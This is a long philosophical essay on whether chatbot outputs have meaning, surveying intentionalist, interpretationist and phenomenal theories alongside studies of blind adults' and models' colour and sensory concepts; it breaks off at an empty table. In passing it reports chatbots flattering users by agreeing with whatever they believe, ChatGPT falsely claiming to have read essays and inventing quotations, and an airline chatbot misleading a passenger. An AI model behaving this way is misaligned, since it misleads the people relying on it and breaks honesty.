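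No training process selected this note, so an account based on training history can't give it a function directly. But training may have selected the habit of writing notes and acting on them, because agents with the habit finished more tasks. The note would then get its function of recording when the mill is closed from that habit, even though the note itself is new. If the habit came from the baker's instructions instead, the note's function would depend on what she wanted the agent to do.

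## Intentions, interpretation and conscious experience as sources of meaning

If the note about the mill gets its function from what the baker wanted, her intentions help fix what it is about. Some philosophers think a mind must always help fix meaning in this way. Others think a word or internal state gets its meaning from its role in a system or community, regardless of what anyone has in mind. People often call this a dispute between subjective and functional meaning, but the subjective side combines three separate claims. The first is that words mean something only if a speaker intends them to. The second is that they mean whatever the best interpretation assigns to them. The third is that only conscious experience can give a state meaning of its own. Someone can hold any of these without the others, and each has different consequences for a language model.

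### The bat in the window

H. P. Grice argued in 1957 that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to affect a listener, partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. Suppose a murderer leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene to make a detective suspect that man. The murderer hasn't told the detective anything, because the trick works only if the detective doesn't recognise the intention behind it.

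*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, applies this tradition to chatbots. The argument is short:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

The case for the first premise starts with ambiguous words. Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see the cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about sports equipment, which would make her sentence true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. They make a similar point about "Malik is quite tall". Said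 of a five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall, the sentence is true if the speaker means tall for his age and false if she means tall for a human being.

They then extend the argument to every word. Sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves, and a community could have adopted any of infinitely many languages. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car or about footwear, depending on the variety. They hold that a speaker connects her words to one set of conventions rather than another by intending to. But she can't make words mean whatever she likes. A British visitor to Toronto can't use "boot" for part of a car if she has no reason to expect her listeners to understand.

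None of this requires Sita to think about conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say her attitudes can be implicit. She has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and if the animal concept is what leads her to speak, that amounts to an intention to talk about the animal.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that describing language models as "stochastic parrots", which produce fluent text without meaning, relies on a Gricean view of meaning. It also calls this view externalist, which is misleading because Grice looked for the source of meaning in the speaker's mind, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to argue that a model's words may refer.

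### When people don't mean what they say

In 1977 Kripke gave a reason to doubt the first premise when he distinguished what a speaker refers to from what her words refer to. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One says, "Jones is raking the leaves." In a sense she has referred to Smith, the man she is looking at, but the name "Jones" still refers to Jones. So what a speaker has in mind at the time needn't decide what her words refer to. Intentions still have a role in Kripke's account, because he explained the name's reference by a general intention to use it for Jones.

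Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that words don't need the general intention either. Their best evidence is slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead. Her answer is false and loses her the point, although she never intended to use the word "rats". In another case, a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests the patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

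Stone and Stojnić explain such cases with psychologists' models of speech. A concept activates an entry in the speaker's mental dictionary, the activation spreads to entries for related words, and the most active entry is selected. They hold that the selected entry determines which word the speaker has used, and that the word's history and conventions determine what it means. Sita's sentence is false on this account too, because the entry for the animal was selected. Her intention and the selected entry both point to the animal, so her case can't show that intentions matter. In slips, the intention and the selected entry differ, and the entry determines the meaning.

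This is good evidence that a word can have its usual meaning without an intention to use that word. But the speaker who makes the slip understands "rats" and usually says what she means, so the case doesn't settle whether a producer with no attitudes could use the word meaningfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still argue that it could not.

Pronouns are a harder test because their reference changes from one sentence to the next. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of grammar choose the referent, using an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The speaker obviously means Thatcher, but readers find the sentence odd, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", because the two clauses are parallel and "her" is in the same position as "Ronald Reagan". This would be surprising if the speaker's intention were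 enough to fix the referent. But the oddness disappears if the speaker stresses "her", and one construction can't show that rules determine what every "this" and "there" refers to.

*Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp, 2025) also separates reference from intention, starting from Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's criticisms of the description theory of names. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp uses David Kaplan's distinction between "subjectivist" and "consumerist" semantics. On a subjectivist semantics, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them. On a consumerist semantics, words already have meanings in the language, and speakers use them ready-made. Pepp thinks that human language has both kinds of meaning and that a model's text has only the consumerist kind, but that the text's meaning is not an illusion.

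Her earlier paper *What Determines the Reference of Names?* (2016) splits the view of Frege and Russell into two theses: (1) a name refers to something because the speaker is thinking of that thing, and (2) thinking of a thing requires some way of identifying it. The woman who can't tell Feynman from Gell-Mann is a counterexample only to the second. She may still be thinking of Feynman when she uses his name. If a model thinks of nobody when it uses the name, that is a real difference between them, even though the name has the same history in both cases.

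Pepp's proposal has to explain which ready-made word a model has used when two words share a spelling. For a person, the entry selected in the mental dictionary can determine which word was used, so the proposal depends heavily on whether a model has anything similar.

### Does a model have the right attitudes?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think it doesn't. Tokens often aren't words, so dividing text into tokens loses information about which units carry meaning. The letters of "bat" get the same vector whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences, and nothing in its calculations identifies the data as language. The model also picks each token partly at random, whereas Sita chooses among expressions that would all convey what she believes.

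The point about "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the first layer, before the surrounding text has changed it. Stone and Stojnić describe how context comes to change the vector for "racket". Training pushes some occurrences of the word in one direction to predict words such as "tennis" and "serve", and others in another direction to predict "din" and "banging". BERT's vectors cluster by sense, which suggests that training does separate the senses this way. The result looks a lot like Sita's two concepts, one of which leads her to speak.

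Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that the model's two states are not concepts of an animal and of a piece of equipment, because they reflect only statistics about tokens. That may be right, but it makes their second premise depend on whether a model's internal states have content. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that training can give such states content, a model could have the implicit attitudes that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it lacks. Their argument therefore can't be used as independent evidence against Coelho Mollo and Millière's view.

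The appeal to randomness seems weaker. Engineers control randomness with a setting called temperature (T), which divides the scores of the possible next tokens before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first token's probability is 84 per cent at T = 1, 63 per cent at T = 2 and 98 per cent at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the model always chooses the token with the highest score. If randomness deprived words of meaning, "bat" could acquire a meaning when an engineer lowered the temperature, which would be strange. Random choice makes a model's answers less consistent, but that counts against its having stable beliefs more than against its words having meaning.

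On a functional account, the further question is whether something in the model does the job of an intention. Michael Bratman argued that an intention commits an agent to a plan and so restricts what it considers next. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported something like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, its activations contained a feature for "rabbit", and the line it wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit".

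A state that selects a word in advance and steers the sentence towards it could settle which of two words the model is using. This is much less than an intention in Grice's sense, which aims to change a listener's mind. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions, because post-training rewards texts rather than the communication of any particular proposition. They imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it is P. A flattering chatbot answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right, but "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. Since it says "yes" even when it contradicts her, its training may have rewarded the word regardless of what it conveys.

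The dispute can be framed as three statements that can't all be true: chatbots' words are meaningful, words are meaningful only if communicative intentions lie behind them, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbots' words are meaningful. Stone and Stojnić accept that they are, but deny that meaning requires communicative intentions. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs are moves in chess although it doesn't intend to follow the rules. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) similarly argues that an exchange with a model is a real conversation even if the model isn't conscious.

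### Meaning by pretence

If a language model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they are so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote them, and call the result ersatz meaning. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the model outputs that a bat can, the user takes "bat" to name the animal because only that reading answers the question. On their view, this reading is the one most likely to teach the user something, but it isn't correct, because the output has no meaning for a reading to match.

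Usefulness alone doesn't refute the view that chatbot output is meaningless, since tree rings are useful too and nobody meant anything by them. False output is harder for this view to explain. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to choose among her essays. It assured her that it was reading every word, and it quoted lines that she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that calling these claims false treats them as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the claims are false within the pretence, as a claim about Sherlock Holmes can be false within the stories. This is consistent, but it makes the falsehood depend partly on Guinzburg, whereas most people would say that the text itself is false.

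They also argue that meaning plays no part in what a model learns. If a community used the same sentences as English speakers but gave them very different meanings, a model trained on its text would end up with the same weights. An externalist such as Koch can accept this, as he can for the models trained on Earth and Twin Earth, because he holds that the words get their reference from the people who wrote the text.

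### Choosing the best interpretation

Some philosophers think the best interpretation of a speaker's behaviour determines what she intends and what her words mean, rather than her intentions explaining how we should interpret her.

Davidson developed this idea by asking how someone could interpret a speaker without a dictionary or any knowledge of her beliefs. He answered with a principle of charity, by which the interpreter should take the speaker to be mostly right and reasonable. In his example, a friend watches a ketch sail by and remarks on the handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands.) The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch. The interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together, because a change in either can explain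 the same remark.

Lewis asked in 1974 how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what he believes, wants and means. He answered that the right interpretation of Karl is the one on which he believes roughly what his evidence supports, acts in ways that would get him what he wants, and generally uses sentences to express what he believes. Daniel Dennett put less weight on language, arguing that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent that has them.

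For example, an engineer who finds the private code "m-5" in the bakery agent's notes might make such a choice by comparing each of three guesses about its meaning with what the agent does.

| What the agent does | "Mill closed on Fridays" | "Mill closed on Thursdays" | "Order at most five sacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders eight sacks on a Monday | fits | fits | conflicts |
| Orders on a Thursday, and nothing arrives | fits | conflicts | fits |
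| Runs short on a Friday and waits a day to order | fits | conflicts | conflicts |

The engineer should choose Fridays even though the mill closes on Thursdays, because the second guess would make the note true but the agent's behaviour pointless. Charity applies to the whole pattern, so the most charitable reading of a system sometimes makes one of its states false. The account therefore leaves room for misrepresentation without appealing to training history. It also explains why a model might have content even though nothing in it resembles a brain, since all that matters is how well the interpretation fits.

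In 1981, Ned Block objected to attributing beliefs on the basis of behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks each one up. Judged only by its behaviour, the machine is as good a candidate for beliefs as a person. Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of just 100 tokens. But the case shows that an interpretation should also fit how a system produces its behaviour. Lewis can require this because his physical facts about Karl include what goes on in Karl's head.

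For language models, flattery is a more practical problem. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its users believe will endorse P to one user and Q to another, so interpreting it as firmly believing either doesn't fit its behavior well. Interpreting it as wanting to agree with the user fits better. But to agree with each user, it has to distinguish P from Q, often across many wordings. The best interpretation may therefore give its states content about the subject of the conversation while denying that it has beliefs about that subject.

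### Whether this makes content depend on the observer

On one view, a text means whatever an actual reader takes it to mean. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) comes close to this view when it locates the source of meaning in the conditions under which recipients of a model's output attribute meaning to it. But the view makes it hard to explain how a reader could be wrong. If one user takes "boot" in a model's answer to mean part of a car and another takes it to mean footwear, the text would mean something different to each, and neither would have misread it. An appeal to shared human practice could solve this problem, but then the practice would determine the meaning, and the individual reader would only have to find it.

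The interpreter in Davidson's, Dennett's and Lewis's accounts is hypothetical. On Lewis's account, the facts about Karl settle his beliefs even if nobody ever interprets him, just as the best move in a chess position is the best even if neither player sees it. Dennett compared beliefs to patterns in data. He wrote in 1991 that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone finds that description. By this standard, the engineer discovered what "m-5" meant to the agent rather than giving it that meaning.

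Which interpretation counts as "best" may still depend partly on the observer. One interpretation might be simpler and another slightly more accurate, and nothing about the agent determines how to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Dennett accepted that two interpretations could then be equally good, with no further fact to decide between them. Lewis hoped that naturalness and his other constraints would rule out such ties. If they don't, the choice is left to the interpreter, though the remaining interpretations may hardly differ.

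A related mistake is to confuse how we find out what a word refers to with what makes it refer. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* notes that we never inspect another person's private thoughts to learn that she is talking about Paris. We go by how she uses the name, answers questions and responds to correction. That is true, but Grice could agree and treat this behavior as evidence of her intentions. Interpretationists make the stronger claim that the behavior is not evidence of any further fact.

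### Cappelen and Dever's adapted theories

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever argue that philosophers built their theories of meaning around people and mistook human details for requirements. They propose taking an externalist theory, asking what its human details contribute, and restating it in more general terms that an AI system could satisfy. For example, Kripke's theory requires a speaker who learns a name to intend to keep its reference. They replace this requirement with a version of Evans's proposal, on which a system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a body of information the system received in training.

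A bank's network that outputs "Maya Lindqvist: high risk" could then refer to Maya because she is the main source of its records under that name, even if some of them are wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the network has no such body of information, since its vectors don't encode what any name stands for. This is hard to reconcile with the probes that recover facts about named places from a model's activations, unless "information" already means something like belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that effects don't generally represent their causes. That objection is sound, and it is why other theories add selection or use to causation.

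According to a review, Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* starts from the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the matching human sentences, then asks how the outputs get those contents. A sceptic who attributes this appearance to readers' pretence won't accept the premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that Cappelen and Dever also favour the interpretation from which people can learn the most. That would make content depend on the observer again, since what people can learn depends on what they already know and want to find out.

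In a later book, the two philosophers go further and credit ChatGPT with beliefs, desires and assertions on a par with a person's. Stone and Stojnić, who quote the book, object that it doesn't explain what communicative intentions would be in such a system. The 2021 proposal doesn't need such an explanation, because it was designed to do without intentions.

### Experience as the only source

Searle thought that interpretation could never fully settle what a mental state means. Wanting water is different from wanting H₂O, because a person can want water without having heard of hydrogen. Yet both desires may lead someone to reach for the same glass, and the same liquid would satisfy both. Searle argued in 1992 that no facts about behaviour or neurons fully capture this difference, and that a state has intrinsic meaning only if it is conscious or could become so.

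Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici have developed a more general view that all intrinsic meaning comes from what it is like to be in a conscious state. Philosophers call such meaning phenomenal intentionality. One argument for this view uses an example from Quine. When a rabbit runs past, a collection of attached rabbit parts runs past too, so every cause and every response that fits the thought "rabbit" also fits "attached rabbit parts". But the thinker seems to know that she is thinking of a rabbit. According to the argument, if nothing outside her experience determines which of the two she is thinking of, her experience must determine it.

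The last step is open to doubt, because experience may not fix reference either. Putnam argued that a mental image, like the ant's line in the sand, doesn't pick out an object by itself. His two Oscars also have the same experiences, but on his account their word "water" refers to different things. Defenders can reply that experience fixes a narrower content, such as "clear liquid that quenches thirst", and that the surroundings fix the rest. If so, experience still doesn't fix reference by itself.

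Unconscious states are another difficulty, since a sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France. Searle can say that her belief could become conscious. Kriegel holds that such states have second-hand meaning, because an ideal interpreter, whose own thoughts are conscious, would assign it to them. An ideal interpreter could also assign content to a language model's states, so they might have the same second-hand meaning.

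Abstract thought is harder still to explain by conscious experience. Descartes pointed out that nobody can picture a figure with 1,000 sides clearly enough to distinguish it from one with 10,000, although everyone can think of one and not the other. Mendelovici answers that very little of such a thought is present in experience, and that the thinker takes this little to stand for the full idea. A functionalist will ask what taking it that way consists in, and the obvious answer is what the thinker goes on to do with it. For example, she will use the formula 180(n − 2)/n to conclude that each angle of a regular figure measures 179.64 degrees if it has 1,000 sides and 179.964 degrees if it has 10,000. A model can draw the same conclusions, so if these conclusions are what distinguish the two thoughts, experience isn't needed to distinguish them.

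The functionalist can treat Quine's rabbit example in a similar way. Someone thinking of rabbits counts one where someone thinking of rabbit parts would count many. Quine replied that we can reinterpret counting along with everything else. But we can also reinterpret the thinker's assurance that she means rabbits, since she would use the same words on either reading. A theory of content has to explain her confidence, but that confidence doesn't prove that experience fixed the content.

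### "The bank is closed"

A woman tells a chatbot that she has a cheque to pay in and asks whether it is worth walking into town. The chatbot outputs "The bank is closed," but the branch is open until five.

If words need intentions to have meaning and models have none, the model's sentence means nothing, and "bank" refers to neither a business nor the side of a river. The woman takes it to mean the business because that reading answers her question, so when she stays at home, her own reading has misled her. Someone who agrees that intentions are needed but accepts functional ones could conclude that "bank" does refer to the business, provided that a state for the financial sense of the word led to the output. Pepp, like Stone and Stojnić, holds that the sentence needs no intention to have meaning. On this view, it is an ordinary English sentence that means the branch is shut, and it is false.

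An interpretationist would look at the model's later output. If it includes a suggestion to pay in the cheque by phone, the sentence is plainly about a business and not a river. If the model repeats its claim when she objects, and recommends going tomorrow, the best interpretation may credit it with a false belief about the branch. If it drops the claim as soon as she says she thought the bank was open, the sentence can keep its meaning, but there is much less reason to credit the model with a belief.

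If only experience gives a state meaning of its own, a model without experience has no thought about the bank. Its sentence can still mean that the branch is shut, as a printed notice on the door would, because people gave those words their meaning. To have a thought about the bank, the model would need an experience that determines what it is thinking about. A vague feeling of effort while composing the answer would not be enough.

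## Whether humans and machines are held to the same standard

The woman who stayed at home hadn't seen the bank's door either. She relied on a report, as people do for uranium, ancient Carthage and much else. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about quarks and ancient cities, which people learn about from testimony, diagrams, instruments and books. If a model's words failed to refer because the model had never encountered the things they name, much of what people say would fail to refer too.

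Fodor's conditions show how easily a standard can become too strict. They counted against a text-only model's state for dogs because dogs affect that state only through people who write the word. But uranium also affects most people's thoughts about it only through other people's words. Fodor replied in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) that people can use experts as instruments. A man who can't tell an elm from a beech can ask a botanist, so elms can control his thoughts about elms through her answers, much as heat controls a thermometer reading. That is a reasonable reply, but a chatbot can also ask its user whether a tree is an elm. If asking is enough for the man, we need a further reason to say it isn't enough for the chatbot.

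### Red without sight

People who have been blind from birth are a closer comparison, because nobody can touch or hear a colour. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in 1985 that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, already knew that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. This is evidence against John Locke's view that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might take "yellow" to be the name of their texture. Blind adults also know that orange and red are similar to each other and different from blue and green. They even tend to judge red heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found the tendency weaker in blind people.

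*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers correlated each person's piles with those of the sighted group. They also scored how consistently sighted people described the piles, giving higher scores when people used fewer words and agreed on them.

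| Sorted by | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group | Consistency of sighted descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Colour was the easiest feature to describe and the one on which blind people differed most from the sighted. If blind people had learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that they mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have feathers, but she can't infer that a polar bear is white from knowing that it is a land mammal.

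The mistakes fit this explanation. When participants had to pick the odd shape out of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65 per cent of the sighted chose the parrot and 63 per cent of the blind chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants thought that hippos have fur. Inference sometimes worked better than sight. Fifty-five per cent of blind participants correctly answered that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants chose skin, because a shark's scales are too fine to see easily.

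Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, object that people may rarely mention a colour even when it is easy to describe. They searched 750 million words of subtitles and found that for 23 of the 30 animals, the colour speakers mentioned most often wasn't the animal's usual one. Speakers called elephants white more often than grey, for instance. They also point out that a blind person has to learn what kind of animal a robin is, probably from language, so inference can't fully replace description. The objection weakens the argument from colour, but it doesn't explain why so many people would say hippos have fur unless they were reasoning from other mammals.

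In a later experiment, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults about objects that nobody could have described to them before. The participants imagined an undiscovered island with its own gems and tools, heard about one object of a given kind and colour, and estimated how likely the next object of that kind was to be the same colour. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that the two groups reasoned alike, both expecting natural things, and objects whose colour has a purpose, to vary less in colour than other objects. Yet only half the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. Marina Bedny, the project's senior researcher, concludes in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but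 Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book, whose colours help to attract children, and an instruction manual, which doesn't need them. Blind people's estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated on average at 0.50 with those of each group. Like the people, GPT-4 assigned more colours to objects whose colours serve a purpose.

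A blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation of the manual's colour included the words "Most I've seen", although it had never seen a manual. It may therefore be copying reasons that sighted people give, and Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it infers colours as people do or relies on memorised text. They note that it can give the usual colours of aardvarks and axolotls. A text-trained model may therefore do better than many blind adults on arbitrary colour facts, though it has also processed far more language than any person could hear.

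### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, made a much broader comparison, using about 4,442 words and existing ratings from two groups, of 829 and 3,500 people. The ratings covered 18 features. Seven, such as how exciting or how concrete something is, don't mention a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, for example how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concern movements of different parts of the body. The table shows the number of features on which the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

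| Model | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also report that models trained with images agreed more closely with people about features related to vision. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, found that the correlation with people's ratings of visual experience rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. Across the 18 features, GPT-4 tended to improve more on those more closely related to vision, with a correlation of 0.77.

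That pattern is suggestive, but images may not be the cause. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily isolate the effect of visual training, because OpenAI had published little about how the two models differed. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text. Gemini was also trained with images, yet it matched people on none of the six senses by the strict count in the table. All four models are now old, but a result from a newer one also casts doubt on a simple link between images and human-like ratings. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images, gave ratings of visual experience that had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

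Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English concepts. For other concepts, the correlation between the model's pattern of similarities and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English result to 0.58. A version trained on questions and answers about the senses improved much less. The model had gained no sensors, so a close match with human ratings can't be a measure of first-hand contact. The gap between people and models also extends beyond the senses. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that 21 models and people list for abstract concepts and found a large and consistent difference.

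As with red-green colour blindness, these differences are a poor test of reference. If a blind man says that bananas are red, he is wrong about bananas, but he can be wrong only because his word "red" already refers to the colour. The same is true of a model that misjudges how much people use their hands to experience a flower. In their printed sample prompt, Xu and colleagues ask how human beings would rate each word, so a model that answers badly lacks knowledge about people's experience, which is different from using words that refer to nothing.

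*Symbols and grounding in large language models* says that researchers still disagree about how far human meaning depends on grounding. A language model's lack of grounding therefore can't by itself rule it out as a model of the human mind.

### Plus and quus

No person could pass some of the tests that machines supposedly fail. Kripke gave the best-known example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, defined as follows:

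- x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both functions. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her past made it true that she meant plus.

She might say that she learned a general method, such as putting two heaps of stones together and counting them. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" too, to mean counting as usual unless either heap has 57 stones or more. She might also say that "plus" comes with a certain feeling, but no feeling determines what she should answer for 68 and 57.

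A more promising answer is that she was disposed to say 125 if anyone asked. Kripke objects that she has no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes. A boy who always forgets to carry will answer 115. We say he means plus and gets it wrong, but his dispositions fit equally well with his meaning some other function and computing it correctly. So the disjunction problem arises for arithmetic as well as for cows and horses.

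Kripke considered whether a machine could do better than a person, since it might embody the rule for addition. But machines break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer meant the machine to compute. Looking inside a language model doesn't remove this difficulty. In the 2025 study that found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning a rhyme, Anthropic's researchers also traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model for its method, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Such work can help predict the model's next answer, but it doesn't determine whether a wrong total for two very long numbers is a mistake in addition or the correct value of another function.

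Lewis could answer that plus is a more natural function than quus, and that this helps make it the function a person means. If so, naturalness would also favour plus for the model.

Kripke's own answer, drawn from Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact about the individual that determines what she means. A community counts someone as meaning addition by "plus" if her answers agree with everyone else's often enough, and it corrects her when they don't. This lets a customer trust a shopkeeper's total. A language model can meet the same condition by giving the expected answers to new sums and changing its answer after a correction, and people already rely on its totals.

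But a pocket calculator also gives 125, and few people would say that it means anything by "+". Either agreement with the community isn't enough for meaning, or people are inconsistent about calculators. The community answer also has a problem even for people, because a whole community has only ever done finitely many sums, and the sceptic can ask whether everyone meant quus. People and models are therefore in the same position on past use, dispositions and inner workings, so any reason to treat them differently has to come from elsewhere.

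### Some first-hand contact

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the idea that indirect links can ground reference, but they still regard a language model's complete dependence on such links as a substantial difference from biological creatures. A blind woman has never seen red, but she has held strawberries, tasted them and heard people call them red. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* suggests that touch makes a difference. Blind participants mimed animals, and objects that people don't handle, less often than sighted participants did, but the two groups didn't differ for objects that people do handle.

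This contact helps to explain how she understands what people tell her, as Harnad argues. It is less obvious why the contact should affect what her word "red" refers to. Tasting a strawberry doesn't put her in contact with its colour, and her word is still linked to the colour through sighted speakers, as a model's is.

The example of the three towns on the Seine suggests one possible reason. Once contact had fixed what two of the names referred to, the relations among the towns fixed the third. Similarly, a person's contact with strawberries, crossings and other people might fix the reference of enough of her words to give the rest definite referents. A text-only model has no words fixed by its own contact and must borrow their reference from the people who wrote its training text. Philosophers who think that words inherit reference will say that borrowing is enough for the model's words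 to refer.

First-hand contact matters more clearly for checking whether a claim is true. Floridi and colleagues accept that an answer can be free of hallucination, as they define it, and still be false, because human sources can contain the same falsehood. They give the example of someone who is unsure whether snow is white or grey. That person can look at some snow, but a text-only model that has learned a mistake from human sources can check it only against more text.

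### Being held to what one says

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom made accountability part of meaning. He asks what distinguishes a person who reports that something is red from a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. Both respond reliably to the colour, but the person also knows that a red thing is coloured and isn't green, and she can use her report as a reason for something else. A text-only model draws these inferences but, unlike the parrot, can't respond to red things.

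Brandom's account includes the commitment a speaker takes on by asserting something, as well as inference. If a clerk says that the bank is closed, a customer can ask how she knows and expect her to withdraw the claim if she has no good answer. Speakers keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. Anyone who repeats the clerk's claim can refer a challenge back to her. A blind adult can therefore be entitled to say that the strawberries are red because a sighted friend said so, but is still responsible for withdrawing the claim if the friend turns out to have been joking.

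A chatbot can give reasons and withdraw a claim, but its commitments often end when the conversation does. Another copy of the same model may be telling a different customer the opposite at the same time, and it isn't clear which copy should answer for the inconsistency. When money is at stake, people hold the company responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misled about bereavement fares.

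That seems right about legal responsibility, but reference can't require that much. A man with severe amnesia may be unable to answer tomorrow for what he says today, yet his words still refer. A small child can talk about her shoes even though her promises don't bind her as an adult's do. Brandom can reply that both take part in a practice in which other people hold them responsible as far as their abilities allow. But then a chatbot differs from them partly in how people treat it, and that might change.

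### What tools and cameras change

An agent with a search tool can check a claim that its training text got wrong, but a web page is still testimony. A tool that runs a program or reads a thermometer gives the agent more than testimony, because the result doesn't depend on what anyone wrote about it. An agent with a camera can look at some strawberries and find that they aren't red. Its concept of red may still come more from text than from anything it has seen, and looking at one strawberry doesn't change its parameters.

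Robots that learn from the results of their own actions have fuller first-hand contact, but only with the things they handle. This contact usually comes after the robot's model has learned from text and images, whereas a child grasps and tastes things before she can talk about them. It is unclear whether the order matters. It might affect how much of the model's vocabulary depends on what the robot has handled, but on a selection-based account of reference, the relevant states need only have been useful to the robot in action.

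Lasting notes reduce another difference between humans and machines, because an agent that corrects a file can act on the correction in later conversations. Tools and cameras help least with accountability. They give an agent better evidence when someone challenges it, but its developers and users still bear the consequences of its mistakes.

The table applies each account to the word "red" and the internal states associated with it. The text-only model has been through post-training, and the robot has learned to fetch red cups by trial and error, with a record of which attempts succeeded. The blind adult is a useful check, because an account is too strict if it implies that her word "red" does not refer to the colour.

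| What fixes reference | Sighted adult | Blind adult | Text-only model | Robot trained through action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
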